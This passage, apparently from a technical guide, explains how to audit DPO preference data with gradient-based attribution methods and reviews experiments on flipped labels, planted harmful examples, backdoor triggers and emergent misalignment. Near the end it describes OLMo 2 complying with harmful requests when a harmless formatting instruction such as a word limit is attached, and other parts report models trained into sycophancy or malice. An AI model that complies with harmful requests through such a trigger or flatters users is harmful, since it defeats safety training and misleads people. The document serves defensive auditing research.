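Ranking the pairs from highest to lowest score against the unwanted target gives P, R, Q, while ranking them from lowest to highest score against the good target gives R, Q, P. The second ranking treats Q as more suspect than P, even though P matches the unwanted behaviour almost perfectly and Q, which teaches the model to write less, pushes against both targets. A pair can score low against the good target just because it opposes something incidental in the good examples.

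The cosine between the two average targets, here −0.28, measures how close they are to being opposites. If this cosine is $c$, the sum of any training pair's two scores has an absolute value of at most $\sqrt{2(1+c)}$. The two scores always cancel when $c=-1$, but at $c=-0.98$ their sum can still reach 0.2, which may be enough to reorder much of a list.

The symmetry does hold fairly well for some behaviours. Min and colleagues replaced their target of short answers with pairs in which the more helpful answer was the longer one. The AUC fell to 0.202, so reversing that ranking would have given 0.798, almost the same as the original 0.800. Length has two obvious opposite directions, but good responses to a harmful request are more varied, since a model can decline, warn, ask a question or offer a safer alternative.

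Zero isn't a reliable cutoff either. Xia and colleagues found no negative scores among their training examples when the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test. An auditor who flagged only examples with negative scores against that target would have flagged nothing, even if some of the data were harmful.

Using the unwanted behaviour as the target and reading the ranking from the top is usually better. Software can still reverse the order, because some methods report the predicted change in the target loss and others the predicted reduction. For Min and colleagues, a positive score means that the pair is predicted to raise the target loss, while a positive LESS score means that the example is predicted to lower it. You can check the order quickly by adding a target pair to the pool, along with a copy whose labels are swapped. With plain gradients, the original should score near the top and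 the copy near the bottom.

### Which checkpoints to use

It is usually best to compute gradients at checkpoints from the preference training that produced the model, because they show the direction in which the pairs were moving the model at the time. Xiao and Aranguri measured OLMo 2's harmful compliance at intermediate DPO checkpoints, using only ten prompts, and found that it emerged gradually, so checkpoints spread over the whole run are safer than two or three from the end.

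Few developers release such checkpoints, and a developer who trained all the weights will have no LoRA weights whose gradients the auditor could store. The auditor can attach a new LoRA addition $BA$ to each checkpoint, but $B$ starts at zero, so changing $A$ has no effect on the model. The gradient for $A$ is therefore zero, and the score can use only the gradient for $B$.

Gradients from the starting model need no further training, and every pair still has the same weight at that point. But these gradients describe only the first step of training. A pair might start to encourage compliance only after other pairs have changed the model, and gradients from the starting model would not show this. Without a warm-up, LESS also did barely better than random selection. Skipping the warm-up might work better in an audit, where the starting model has already learned to answer like an assistant,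 but this needs testing for each model.

The remaining option is a fresh warm-up run, in which the auditor trains the starting model on a random 5% of the pairs and saves checkpoints. This supplies the LoRA weights and the Adam averages, but the warm-up model may never learn the behaviour. In the OLMo 2 pool of 378,341 pairs, 5% is about 18,900. If 1% of the pool is responsible for a behaviour, the sample will contain about 190 of the responsible pairs, and if only 200 pairs are responsible, about ten. The auditor should therefore run the target prompts through the warm-up checkpoints. If the behaviour doesn't appear at any of them, the scores come from a stage of training before the model learned it, and a larger warm-up is worth the extra compute.

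How closely a method follows the real training run can matter a great deal. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and tested how well four methods predicted the retrained models' results on 50 test passages.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, each treated as constant | 0.39 |
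| EK-FAC | One checkpoint and an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint, an approximate Hessian and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the result would change if each example had counted slightly more or less. The auditor must rerun the training with compatible software and save enough intermediate states to retrace it. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, particularly when the exact order of the examples matters. The table doesn't include LESS, and training a small model on ordinary text is quite different from DPO. Even so, correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 are a reason for caution when interpreting the order of individual pairs in a ranking from a method that needs less computation.

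Quirke and colleagues also mention that averaging results over several training runs can improve accuracy. Two or three warm-up runs on different random samples would provide results to average and show how much the ranking depends on the sample.

### Combining the target pairs

With 150 target pairs, each training pair has 150 similarities at each checkpoint, and the auditor has to combine them into one number. Auditors usually average the target gradients and compare each training pair with the result. Averaging cancels what is specific to individual prompts and keeps what the target pairs share. DPO gradients tend to be longer for longer responses, so a few long answers can dominate the average unless the auditor first scales each target gradient to length 1. An example configuration from Quirke and colleagues includes this scaling.

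Averaging the target gradients works badly when the behaviour comes in distinct forms. Suppose half the gradients are (3, 4) and the other half are (3, −4), so their average is (3, 0). A training pair that matches the first form exactly has a cosine of only 0.6 with this average, while a pair with gradient (5, 0), which matches neither form exactly, has a cosine of 1.

Taking the maximum over the target pairs solves this problem, since a training pair can then score high by matching a single example. But the highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. Projecting to 8,192 numbers gives each cosine near zero a typical error of 0.011, so if the errors are independent, a training pair unrelated to every target would still score about 0.03. One odd target example can also fill the top of the list with its own near matches. Finally, the maximum hides opposition, so a pair that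 opposes 149 targets and weakly matches one would look mildly suspicious. When Xiao and Aranguri computed both kinds of score from the model's internal activations rather than gradients, the scores against the average centred on zero, while the maximum scores were all positive.

In the retraining tests, the average worked better for removing large numbers of individual pairs, and the maximum worked better for identifying which source models had supplied the bad responses. This comparison covers only one behaviour, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as a rule. As a compromise, the auditor can sort the target pairs into a few types, such as insults, surveillance and dangerous instructions, and average within each type, which is close to what LESS does with subtasks. Keeping a separate ranking for each type also lets the auditor see which type put a pair on the list.

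### How many pairs to flag

Even a fairly accurate score will flag mostly innocent pairs when the guilty ones are rare. Take the OLMo 2 pool and assume that 1% of its 378,341 pairs, or about 3,783, are responsible for the behaviour. Assume also that the chosen cut-off catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The auditor then has

$$0.80\times 3{,}783\approx 3{,}027$$

correctly flagged pairs and

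$$0.05\times 374{,}558\approx 18{,}728$$

false alarms. Only 14% of the flagged pairs are responsible.

All three rates are assumptions, and 5% may be much too optimistic. In Min and colleagues' tests with swapped labels, a cut-off that caught 80% of the bad pairs also flagged 34% of the other pairs in the length-bias test and 51% in the sycophancy test. The table applies these rates, and those of an invented stricter cut-off, to the same pool.

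| Cut-off | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged pairs that are responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 80% | 5% | 3,027 | 18,728 | 14% |
| Length-bias rates | 80% | 34% | 3,027 | about 126,000 | 2.3% |
| Sycophancy rates | 80% | 51% | 3,027 | about 191,000 | 1.6% |
| Stricter, invented | 20% | 0.2% | 757 | 749 | 50% |

The stricter cut-off misses four-fifths of the responsible pairs, but half of the pairs it flags are responsible. It would suit an auditor who wants examples to read, or who wants to find a faulty source of data and search it more thoroughly. A longer list suits an auditor who plans to retrain without the flagged pairs, if losing thousands of harmless pairs does little damage. If 3,783 pairs are responsible, a list of 30,000 cannot be more than 13% correct, even with a perfect ranking.

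The proportion of responsible pairs is usually unknown, so it makes sense to try several cut-offs. The shape of the scores can suggest the first one. When Xia and colleagues sorted their training examples by similarity to each target task, a small group had relatively high scores, followed by a sharp drop and then a long, smooth decline. The sharp drop is a convenient first cut-off, although the causes may not all lie above it. It also makes sense to check for near-duplicates, because identical pairs get identical scores and one repeated prompt can take up much of a short list. Xia and colleagues warn that two copies of an example probably don't have twice the effect of one.

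Trying different targets and cut-offs is practical only if the auditor keeps the gradient features. For this pool, with 8,192 numbers per pair, four checkpoints and two bytes per number, they take up

$$378{,}341\times 8{,}192\times 4\times 2\approx 24.8\ \text{billion bytes}$$

or about 25 gigabytes. Computing the gradients is the larger expense. Xiao and Aranguri put it at 128 hours on an H100 processor, or about $320, for this dataset. The software from Quirke and colleagues can also score each pair as it goes and discard the gradient, which saves storage but means repeating the computation for every target set that wasn't ready at the start.

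### Checks before trusting the ranking

Even a meaningless target set produces a ranking. A random control shows what the scores look like when the target contains no consistent behaviour. The auditor picks half of the target pairs at random, swaps their labels, and scores the pool again. The prompts and responses stay the same, but the swapped pairs now largely cancel the others' push toward the unwanted behaviour. Repeating this twenty times shows how high the top scores can get by chance. If the real target's highest scores are no higher than these, or if the same pairs keep appearing at the top, the ranking probably reflects something other than the behaviour.

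The auditor should then vary things that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as the warm-up sample, the random seed, the projection matrix and which half of the target set is used. Two random lists of 1,000 pairs from this pool would share two or three pairs on average, so an overlap of 600 would be strong evidence of a stable ranking, while an overlap of 30 would mean that most of the list depends on chance. Published results provide little evidence about this kind of overlap. Xia and colleagues ran LESS with three different warm-up samples, and the final scores for Llama-2-7B varied by only about half a point, but three quite different selections could have been equally useful. Xiao and Aranguri compared eight random samples of test prompts and training pairs and saw the same broad clusters of behaviour each time, which is evidence that the clusters are stable but not that the position of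 any one pair is. Stability alone is also weak evidence that a ranking is correct, because a score that mostly measured length would be very stable.

People who know that the score flagged a pair tend to find something wrong with it, so reading the flagged pairs is more informative when the reader doesn't know which ones they are. Min and colleagues took the 100 most suspicious pairs from a real preference dataset with its original labels and compared them with 100 random pairs. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, chose the more helpful and honest response in each pair or declared a tie, without knowing which response the original label favoured.

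| Target used for the ranking | Mislabelled among the top 100 | Mislabelled among 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, helpful answers | 47 | 13 |
| Helpful answers without flattery | 55 | 33 |

Both differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The random pairs provide a necessary baseline, since 55 bad labels in 100 would look far more impressive if we didn't know that a random sample had 33. However, the annotators judged whether a label was wrong, and a wrong label need not have caused the unwanted behaviour. Annotators reading blind would also miss any pair that did cause it but whose label looks reasonable.

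Finally, the auditor can run the same method on a behaviour whose cause is already known. Quirke and colleagues provide such a test using a set of invented facts. Their software counts how many of the training texts that logically imply a given answer appear among a ranking's top results. For preference data, bold type is a convenient first test. The auditor builds a target set of answer pairs that differ only in whether they use bold type, and marks the bold version as chosen. A short script can then find every training pair whose chosen response has more bold markers than the rejected one. If these pairs are no more common at the top of the ranking than in a random sample, the method is unlikely to find the pairs behind a subtler change, such as a greater willingness to help with spying.

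## Tests with planted bad labels and planted harmful examples

In a planted-label test, the experimenter corrupts part of the training data, trains a model on all of it, and checks how high the corrupted examples rank. Min and colleagues ran two such tests on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two replies in a conversation.

### Flipped labels in a human preference dataset

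Each test used 15,000 pairs. For the length test, the researchers picked a fifth of the pairs at random and labelled the longer response as the chosen one. Most of these pairs already favoured the longer response, so only 984 labels changed, or 6.56% of the dataset. For the sycophancy test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated every response for flattery and undue agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers flipped the label if the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels.

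They then trained a reward model on each dataset, using Llama-3-8B with LoRA, and scored the training pairs with influence functions. The target sets represented good behaviour. One had 2,629 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the other had 171 in which they preferred the less sycophantic one. A training pair ranked high if it was predicted to raise the loss on these targets.

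To avoid inverting the Hessian, Min and colleagues used DataInf, an approximation that replaces the inverse of an average over training pairs with an average of inverses, each of which has a simple formula. If $g$ is the target gradient, $v$ the gradient of the pair being scored, and $v_1,\dots,v_n$ the gradients of all the training pairs, then

$$g^\top H^{-1}v \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g\cdot v-\frac{(g\cdot v_i)(v_i\cdot v)}{\lambda+\|v_i\|^2}\right)$$

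where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The first term is plain gradient similarity, and the second discounts directions that other training pairs share. Suppose $\lambda=1$, the target gradient is (1, 1), and every training pair has gradient (3, 0). Candidates with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a dot product of 1 with the target. The first loses $3\times3/10=0.9$ because the training data already push along its direction, which leaves 0.1. The second keeps its full score.

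The formula contains only dot products, so compressed gradients are enough. The compression method, OPORP, shuffles the 42 million entries of a gradient, gives each a random sign, divides them into 65,536 bins, and adds up the roughly 640 entries in each bin. As in LESS's projection, the random signs make unrelated terms cancel on average. OPORP takes less computation than LESS's projection because each entry goes into one sum instead of thousands. It cut each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes and made the whole calculation about 2.5 times as fast. Detection hardly changed, with the AUC going from 0.794 to 0.800 in the length test and from 0.715 to 0.711 in the sycophancy test.

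The table compares these scores with simpler ones. For each planted pair, precision is the share of pairs ranked at or above it that are planted. Average precision is the mean of these values over all planted pairs. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the planted pairs' share of the data.

| Method | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Average precision, length | Average precision, sycophancy |
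|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the target set | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Distance to nearest target neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.042 |

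The two distance methods compare the model's hidden states for a training pair with those for the target pairs. Influence functions did clearly better than all four alternatives, but their average precision was only 0.237, so most flags were wrong by this test's standard. None of the alternatives was a plain gradient-similarity score, so we can't tell from these results how much the second term in DataInf contributed.

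Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response in each pair was more helpful. Each model picks a response but doesn't rank the pairs, so it has no AUC. At the same false-alarm rates, the influence functions detected more planted flips than either model. The difference was 5.3% for GPT-4o and 25.6% for Gemini in the length test, and 14.8% and 11.9% in the sycophancy test. Both models are from 2024, so a current model might do better.

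A baseline that the researchers did not report would have been stronger than the four in the table. In every planted length flip, the chosen response is the longer one, so a rule that flags all such pairs would catch every flip. About a third of the labels in the altered fifth had to change. If the rest of the data is similar, about 28% of the unflipped pairs have a shorter chosen response, and the rule's AUC is

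$$\frac{1.00+0.28}{2}=0.64$$

The length rule does a little better than the reward model's confidence, and it needs neither gradients nor a trained model. Influence functions score much higher, with an AUC of 0.800. But when Min and colleagues took the target pairs from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic-HH, the influence functions' AUC was 0.620, no better than the length rule's.

### Relabelling the flagged pairs

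Min and colleagues then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the reward model. They measured accuracy separately on validation pairs where people preferred the shorter response and pairs where they preferred the longer one. The last column averages the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Training labels | Shorter preferred | Longer preferred | All 6,121 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
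| With planted flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Top 3.28% relabelled | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Top 6.56% relabelled | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Top 9.84% relabelled | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels, no planted flips | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

The researchers emphasise the first column, where relabelling raised accuracy by 14 points, to above the level reached with the original labels. They suggest that relabelling also corrected errors already in the data. However, the pairs in this column served as the target set, and accuracy on the other group fell. Overall accuracy never reached 50%, the level expected from guessing.

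The model trained on the original labels gave the shorter response a higher reward 58.5% of the time when people had preferred it, and 58.2% of the time when they had not. Unless the figures contain an error, this model had learned a slight bias towards short responses and almost nothing else about what people prefer. Relabelling strengthened that bias, which is good evidence that the flagged pairs affect how the model scores length, but weak evidence that correcting them produces a better reward model.

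In the sycophancy test, relabelling 6.26% of the pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where people preferred the less sycophantic response, and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs where they preferred the more sycophantic one. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels. With only 321 pairs in the two groups, the difference between 70% and 68% is too small to mean much.

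The original labels also contain errors, and a planted-label test counts these as false alarms when a method flags them. In the blind check, annotators found errors in 13% of random pairs. At that rate, the unflipped pairs in the planted length test would include about 1,800 natural errors, almost twice the number of planted ones. The average precision of 0.237 therefore probably understates how often the flagged labels were wrong.

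### Recovering a labeller's habits

In another experiment, Min and colleagues looked for the labelling habit that had produced a set of bad labels. HelpSteer2 includes ratings of every response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They simulated an expert and a novice, who each preferred the response with the higher weighted total of these four ratings but used different weights. The novice labelled 8,218 training pairs, and the expert labelled 432 target pairs.

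After training a reward model on the novice's labels, the researchers split the training pairs at the median influence score. They fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the suspicious half from the other half using the four ratings, and gave the classifier's weights to the novice. Agreement with the expert improved by 15.8% from about 73%. The same procedure with the two distance methods reduced agreement.

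The median split flagged half the pairs as suspicious, although the two labellers disagreed on only about 27%. At least 46% of the flagged pairs must therefore have had the label the expert would have chosen. The scores still revealed the difference between the two strategies because the classifier averaged over thousands of pairs. An auditor who has ratings or other metadata for each pair could use flagged pairs in the same way to work out what kind of response the labellers favoured.

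### Toxic examples and the refusals that resemble them

Tests on instruction data compare more scoring methods than Min and colleagues did. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace model behaviour to training data, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They ran the test separately with unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. The target set contained 10 or 30 other unsafe examples from the same source. A harder version also included 66 to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

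The table gives average precision over the three sources for two models with about 1 billion parameters. DataInf and EK-FAC approximate influence functions, and WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise harmful content. Jiao and colleagues ran LESS with a single checkpoint to save computation.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, refusals added | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, refusals added |
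|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| DataInf | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| EK-FAC | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Hidden-state cosine | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard, no training model needed | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Dividing by the lengths of the gradients helped more than correcting for curvature. The dot product and the two influence approximations scored similarly, and all three cosine methods beat them in both versions of the test. Without refusals, LESS scored 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B and the dot product scored 0.37.

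With the refusals added, every attribution method became much less accurate, while WildGuard's accuracy hardly changed. The reason is clearest on JailbreakBench. Without refusals, all five gradient methods ranked its unsafe examples almost perfectly on both small models. The harder version had 70 unsafe examples and 100 refusals. A method that recognised harmful topics but could not distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal would have an average precision of about $70/170=0.41$. The dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC all scored between 0.37 and 0.40, so their earlier success may have come entirely from recognising the topic. The cosine and LESS scored between 0.43 and 0.60.

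A preference pair often contains a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, so auditing preference data is an almost pure case of this difficulty. The subtraction in the DPO gradient should help, but Jiao and colleagues did not measure how much, because they scored single responses.

### Targets made from the model's own answers

For the main experiments, they took the target responses from the datasets. When they instead used harmful responses written by the trained Pythia model, average precision on XSTest-response and JailbreakBench fell to 0.007 or less for every gradient method, about what a random ranking would give. This matters for auditing because an auditor who starts from observed misbehaviour would also build the target set from the model's own responses.

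Jiao and colleagues blame noisy gradients, and there is a mathematical reason to expect them. If a model samples responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ from its own probabilities, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the model's responses to a prompt are harmful. Their average gradient is then only $1-q$ times the difference between it and the average gradient of the other responses. The Pythia model gave harmful answers to 74% of the XSTest-response prompts, which would leave about a quarter of the signal. On JailbreakBench the rate was 39%, so this shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation there.

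A target that subtracts the gradient of an acceptable response restores the full difference. The judge-weighted target that Quirke and colleagues describe does much the same. DATE-LM included neither target, so an auditor who uses the model's own answers should check the method on a behaviour with a known cause.

### Finding unsafe examples and reducing unsafe behaviour

In the version without refusals, Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained. They then used GPT-4o to judge how often each retrained model gave a fully harmful answer. These were the results for XSTest-response.

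| Training data | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 74% | 68% | 86% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 58% | 54% | 72% |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 80% | 66% | 86% |
| No unsafe examples at all | 62% | 52% | 62% |

WildGuard was better than LESS at identifying unsafe examples, but removing the ones LESS picked reduced unsafe behaviour more. On Llama-3.1-8B, hidden-state similarity ranked the unsafe examples from JailbreakBench almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.98, but retraining without the 30 examples it ranked highest raised the rate of harmful answers to JailbreakBench prompts from 60% to 74%. Retraining without LESS's top 30 lowered the rate to 55%.

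These differences could partly be chance. Every rate for XSTest-response is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a test of only 50 answers, five for each of ten prompts. But nearly all of the 30 examples that hidden-state similarity picked must have been unsafe, and removing them did not make that model safer. A method that recognises bad examples more accurately may not be better at finding the ones that affected the model's behaviour.

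Another weakness of the test is that it counts the planted examples as the only correct result, although they caused only part of the behaviour. Even without them, the models gave fully harmful answers at least half the time (bottom row of the table).

### Gradients of the hidden states

The planted examples had a much stronger effect in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). For its main test, the paper fine-tuned three chat models on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 ordinary ones. The models then complied with 99% to 100% of harmful requests in a separate test set, compared with 0.5% to 11.4% after training on clean data alone. The harmful examples as a group almost certainly caused the increase.

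The paper's own method, RepT, uses two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which describes how that state would have to change for the model to begin that response. RepT joins the two vectors and computes the cosine similarity between the result and the corresponding joined vector for a harmful test answer. The table gives average precision for RepT and five methods that use parameter gradients.

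| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Influence function | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| TracIn | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LESS was again the best of the parameter-gradient methods. Between 90% and 98% of its top ten examples were harmful, but only 24% to 29% of its top 250 were. It would have helped an auditor find harmful examples to read, but removing the top 250 would have deleted mostly harmless data and left most of the harmful examples in place.

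DataInf performed poorly in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, but Min and colleagues used the same approximation successfully. Either of two differences could explain this. Min and colleagues' reward model computes one number for each response, so averaging over tokens does not inflate the gradients of short responses. They also averaged over a large target set, whereas *Where Did It Go Wrong?* traced each harmful answer separately.

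The order of the methods also depends on what the experimenter plants. In another test, the same paper added 100 examples with a factual error, such as giving the chemical symbol for silver as Na, to 900 clean ones. DataInf scored between 0.43 and 0.58, and LESS between 0.25 and 0.33. In a third test, the examples to be found all began with "TY", a trigger for an altered response. LESS scored between 0.05 and 0.11, compared with about 0.05 for random ranking. RepT was again almost perfect.

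RepT's results with harmful examples may be partly due to the prompts. The harmful examples had harmful requests and the others were ordinary instructions, so the first vector alone contained a strong clue. In DATE-LM, adding refusals reduced the average precision of hidden-state similarity on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.99 to 0.59. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* did not include refusals among its ordinary examples, so its test could not show whether RepT's second vector separates refusals from harmful answers. It might, since the two usually begin with different words.

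For preference data, the first vector would not help find wrong labels. The chosen and rejected responses have the same prompt, so swapping them leaves the hidden state at the prompt's last token unchanged. All the information about the label would have to come from the second vector, which covers only the first token of each response. That vector would contain little information about the label if both responses begin with the same word.

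### Using a concept as the target

A gradient taken on one harmful answer represents everything in that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model trained on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers traced this answer with influence functions, and the highest-ranked training examples were associated with legal terms, tax relief and dining. These examples had more to do with the answer's incidental wording than with its malice.

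Their solution is to replace the target loss with a measure of the trait itself. They start with a direction $v$ in the space of the model's hidden states that represents the trait, such as malice. One way to find a direction of this kind is to subtract the average hidden state of responses without the trait from that of responses with it. For a target example $x'$ with hidden state $a(x')$, the quantity to trace is $f_v(x')=v\cdot a(x')$, which measures how strongly the trait is present. The score of a training example $z$ is then, apart from its sign,

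$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

This is still an influence function, but a word such as "privacy" in the target answer now matters only if it affects the measured trait.

Kowal and colleagues also explain why much simpler scores sometimes work. Let $J(x')$ and $J(z)$ be matrices that describe how small changes in the parameters alter the hidden states for the target and the training example. If one drops the Hessian, the chain rule gives

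$$I_v(z)\approx v^\top J(x')\,J(z)^\top\,\nabla_a\ell(z)$$

The product $J(x')J(z)^\top$ describes how far a change made by training on $z$ carries over to the target prompt. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves $v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$, which no longer involves the parameters. The negative of this gradient points roughly from the model's own response $\hat y$ toward the training response $y$, so a further approximation is

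$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,\hat y)\big]$$

Kowal and colleagues call this the projection difference. It measures how much more of the trait the training response has than the model's own answer. Their vector filter, $v\cdot a(x,y)$, omits the second term. In a preference pair, the rejected response could replace $\hat y$. Xiao and Aranguri used activation scores of this general kind on OLMo 2.

Each approximation makes the calculation faster. For 1,000 examples, the influence function took 1,161 seconds, Concept Influence 1,170, the projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57. The first two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian. Using the identity matrix is the weakest step, because it assumes that a training example's effect on its own hidden states carries over unchanged to the target prompt.

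### Tests on emergent misalignment

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Each dataset was half benign and half bad. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the training examples, and retrained on parts of each ranking. A language model then scored the retrained models' answers for malice from 0 to 100.

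Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced malice in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often produced a more malicious model than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a malice score of about 1, and training on the selected part gave roughly ten times that. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, and it also did better when the researchers measured sycophancy instead of malice.

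The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with extreme opinions and bad medical advice. They were unreliable on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong calculation contains nothing malicious for a malice direction to detect, even if training on many of them makes the model more malicious. Gradients can in principle capture that effect because they describe how training changes the parameters. An auditor who suspects that a behaviour came from data that looks unrelated to it therefore has a reason to spend compute on gradients.

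Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations with about 2% to 3% toxic data. The vector filter did best. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole English portion raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score, with a malice score of 0.8. The difference in malice is small on a 100-point scale, but it suggests that the simplest score can be good enough when the unwanted data is openly toxic.

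### Why planted examples are easier to find

Planted examples usually come from one source and have one form. All the flipped length labels follow the same rule, and the unsafe examples in each DATE-LM test come from a single dataset. A method can therefore succeed by recognising the source. Jiao and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results on JailbreakBench to its highly structured examples. In a real preference dataset, the pairs behind a behaviour may come from many labellers and source models, with no common wording.

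The experimenter also knows what to look for. In DATE-LM, the target examples came from the same dataset as the planted ones, and Min and colleagues took theirs from Anthropic-HH. An auditor who has seen only the model's behaviour has to guess what the responsible pairs look like. Results were much weaker with targets from HelpSteer2, which suggests how much worse the method could do for an auditor. Even in that test, the researchers knew that the bias concerned length.

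Planted examples nearly always display the behaviour the experimenter wants to trace, but a model can also learn a behaviour from examples that don't display it, as when it learns sycophancy from neutral pairs. A method that performs well on obvious examples could miss such pairs entirely. The mathematics dataset from Kowal and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and the simpler methods failed on it.

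A stricter test for DPO data would combine several of these difficulties. The experimenter could take pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer from three unrelated sources, and swap the labels on half the pairs from each. The other half would keep their correct labels and serve as look-alikes, with the same kinds of prompts and responses. The target set would use only one of the sources, so a method would have to find swapped pairs from the other two without relying on shared wording. The experimenter would also need to train one model with the swaps and another without them, to check that the swaps changed the behaviour before grading any method on finding them.

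## A retraining test on a real preference dataset

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, tested attribution scores on a behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had picked it up during ordinary DPO training. Xiao and Aranguri ranked Ai2's training pairs, removed or swapped the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model from its SFT checkpoint. They did this about 40 times, using several ranking methods, including a version of LESS.

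### Harmful requests with a harmless instruction attached

The behaviour appears when a user adds a harmless formatting instruction to a harmful request. One prompt asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to it from each model. The SFT model always refused, with or without the word limit. The DPO model also always refused the plain request, but complied with the word-limited version in 95% of samples.

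Most prompts have a much weaker effect. Xiao and Aranguri collected 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of real conversations with chatbots, and the DPO model gave harmful answers to them about 7.6% of the time. The rate was 25% in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Added instructions unrelated to the harm also work, such as asking for formal English or only exclamation marks. Safety tests that use plain harmful requests would miss this behaviour.

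Xiao and Aranguri give two different accounts of how they found the behaviour. In the paper, they credit a clustering method. For random user prompts and training pairs, they measured how closely the change in the model's answer to each prompt resembled the contrast between the two responses in each pair. They then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group contained harmful prompts that only the DPO model answered, along with pairs whose chosen response complied and whose rejected response refused. Other groups captured bold headings and longer replies to greetings. In a post for Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, they write that they first noticed the behaviour because of the unusual format of some LMSYS prompts, and they don't claim that clustering alone would find it again. The clusters are therefore decent evidence that DPO made the model more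 willing to comply with harmful requests in general, but weaker evidence that an auditor with no hints would discover this particular trigger.

### Where the pairs came from

Ai2 built the 378,341 pairs automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. If GPT-4o gave a harmful answer the highest grade for keeping to the requested format, as in the invented pair about private messages, the rejected response could easily be a refusal.

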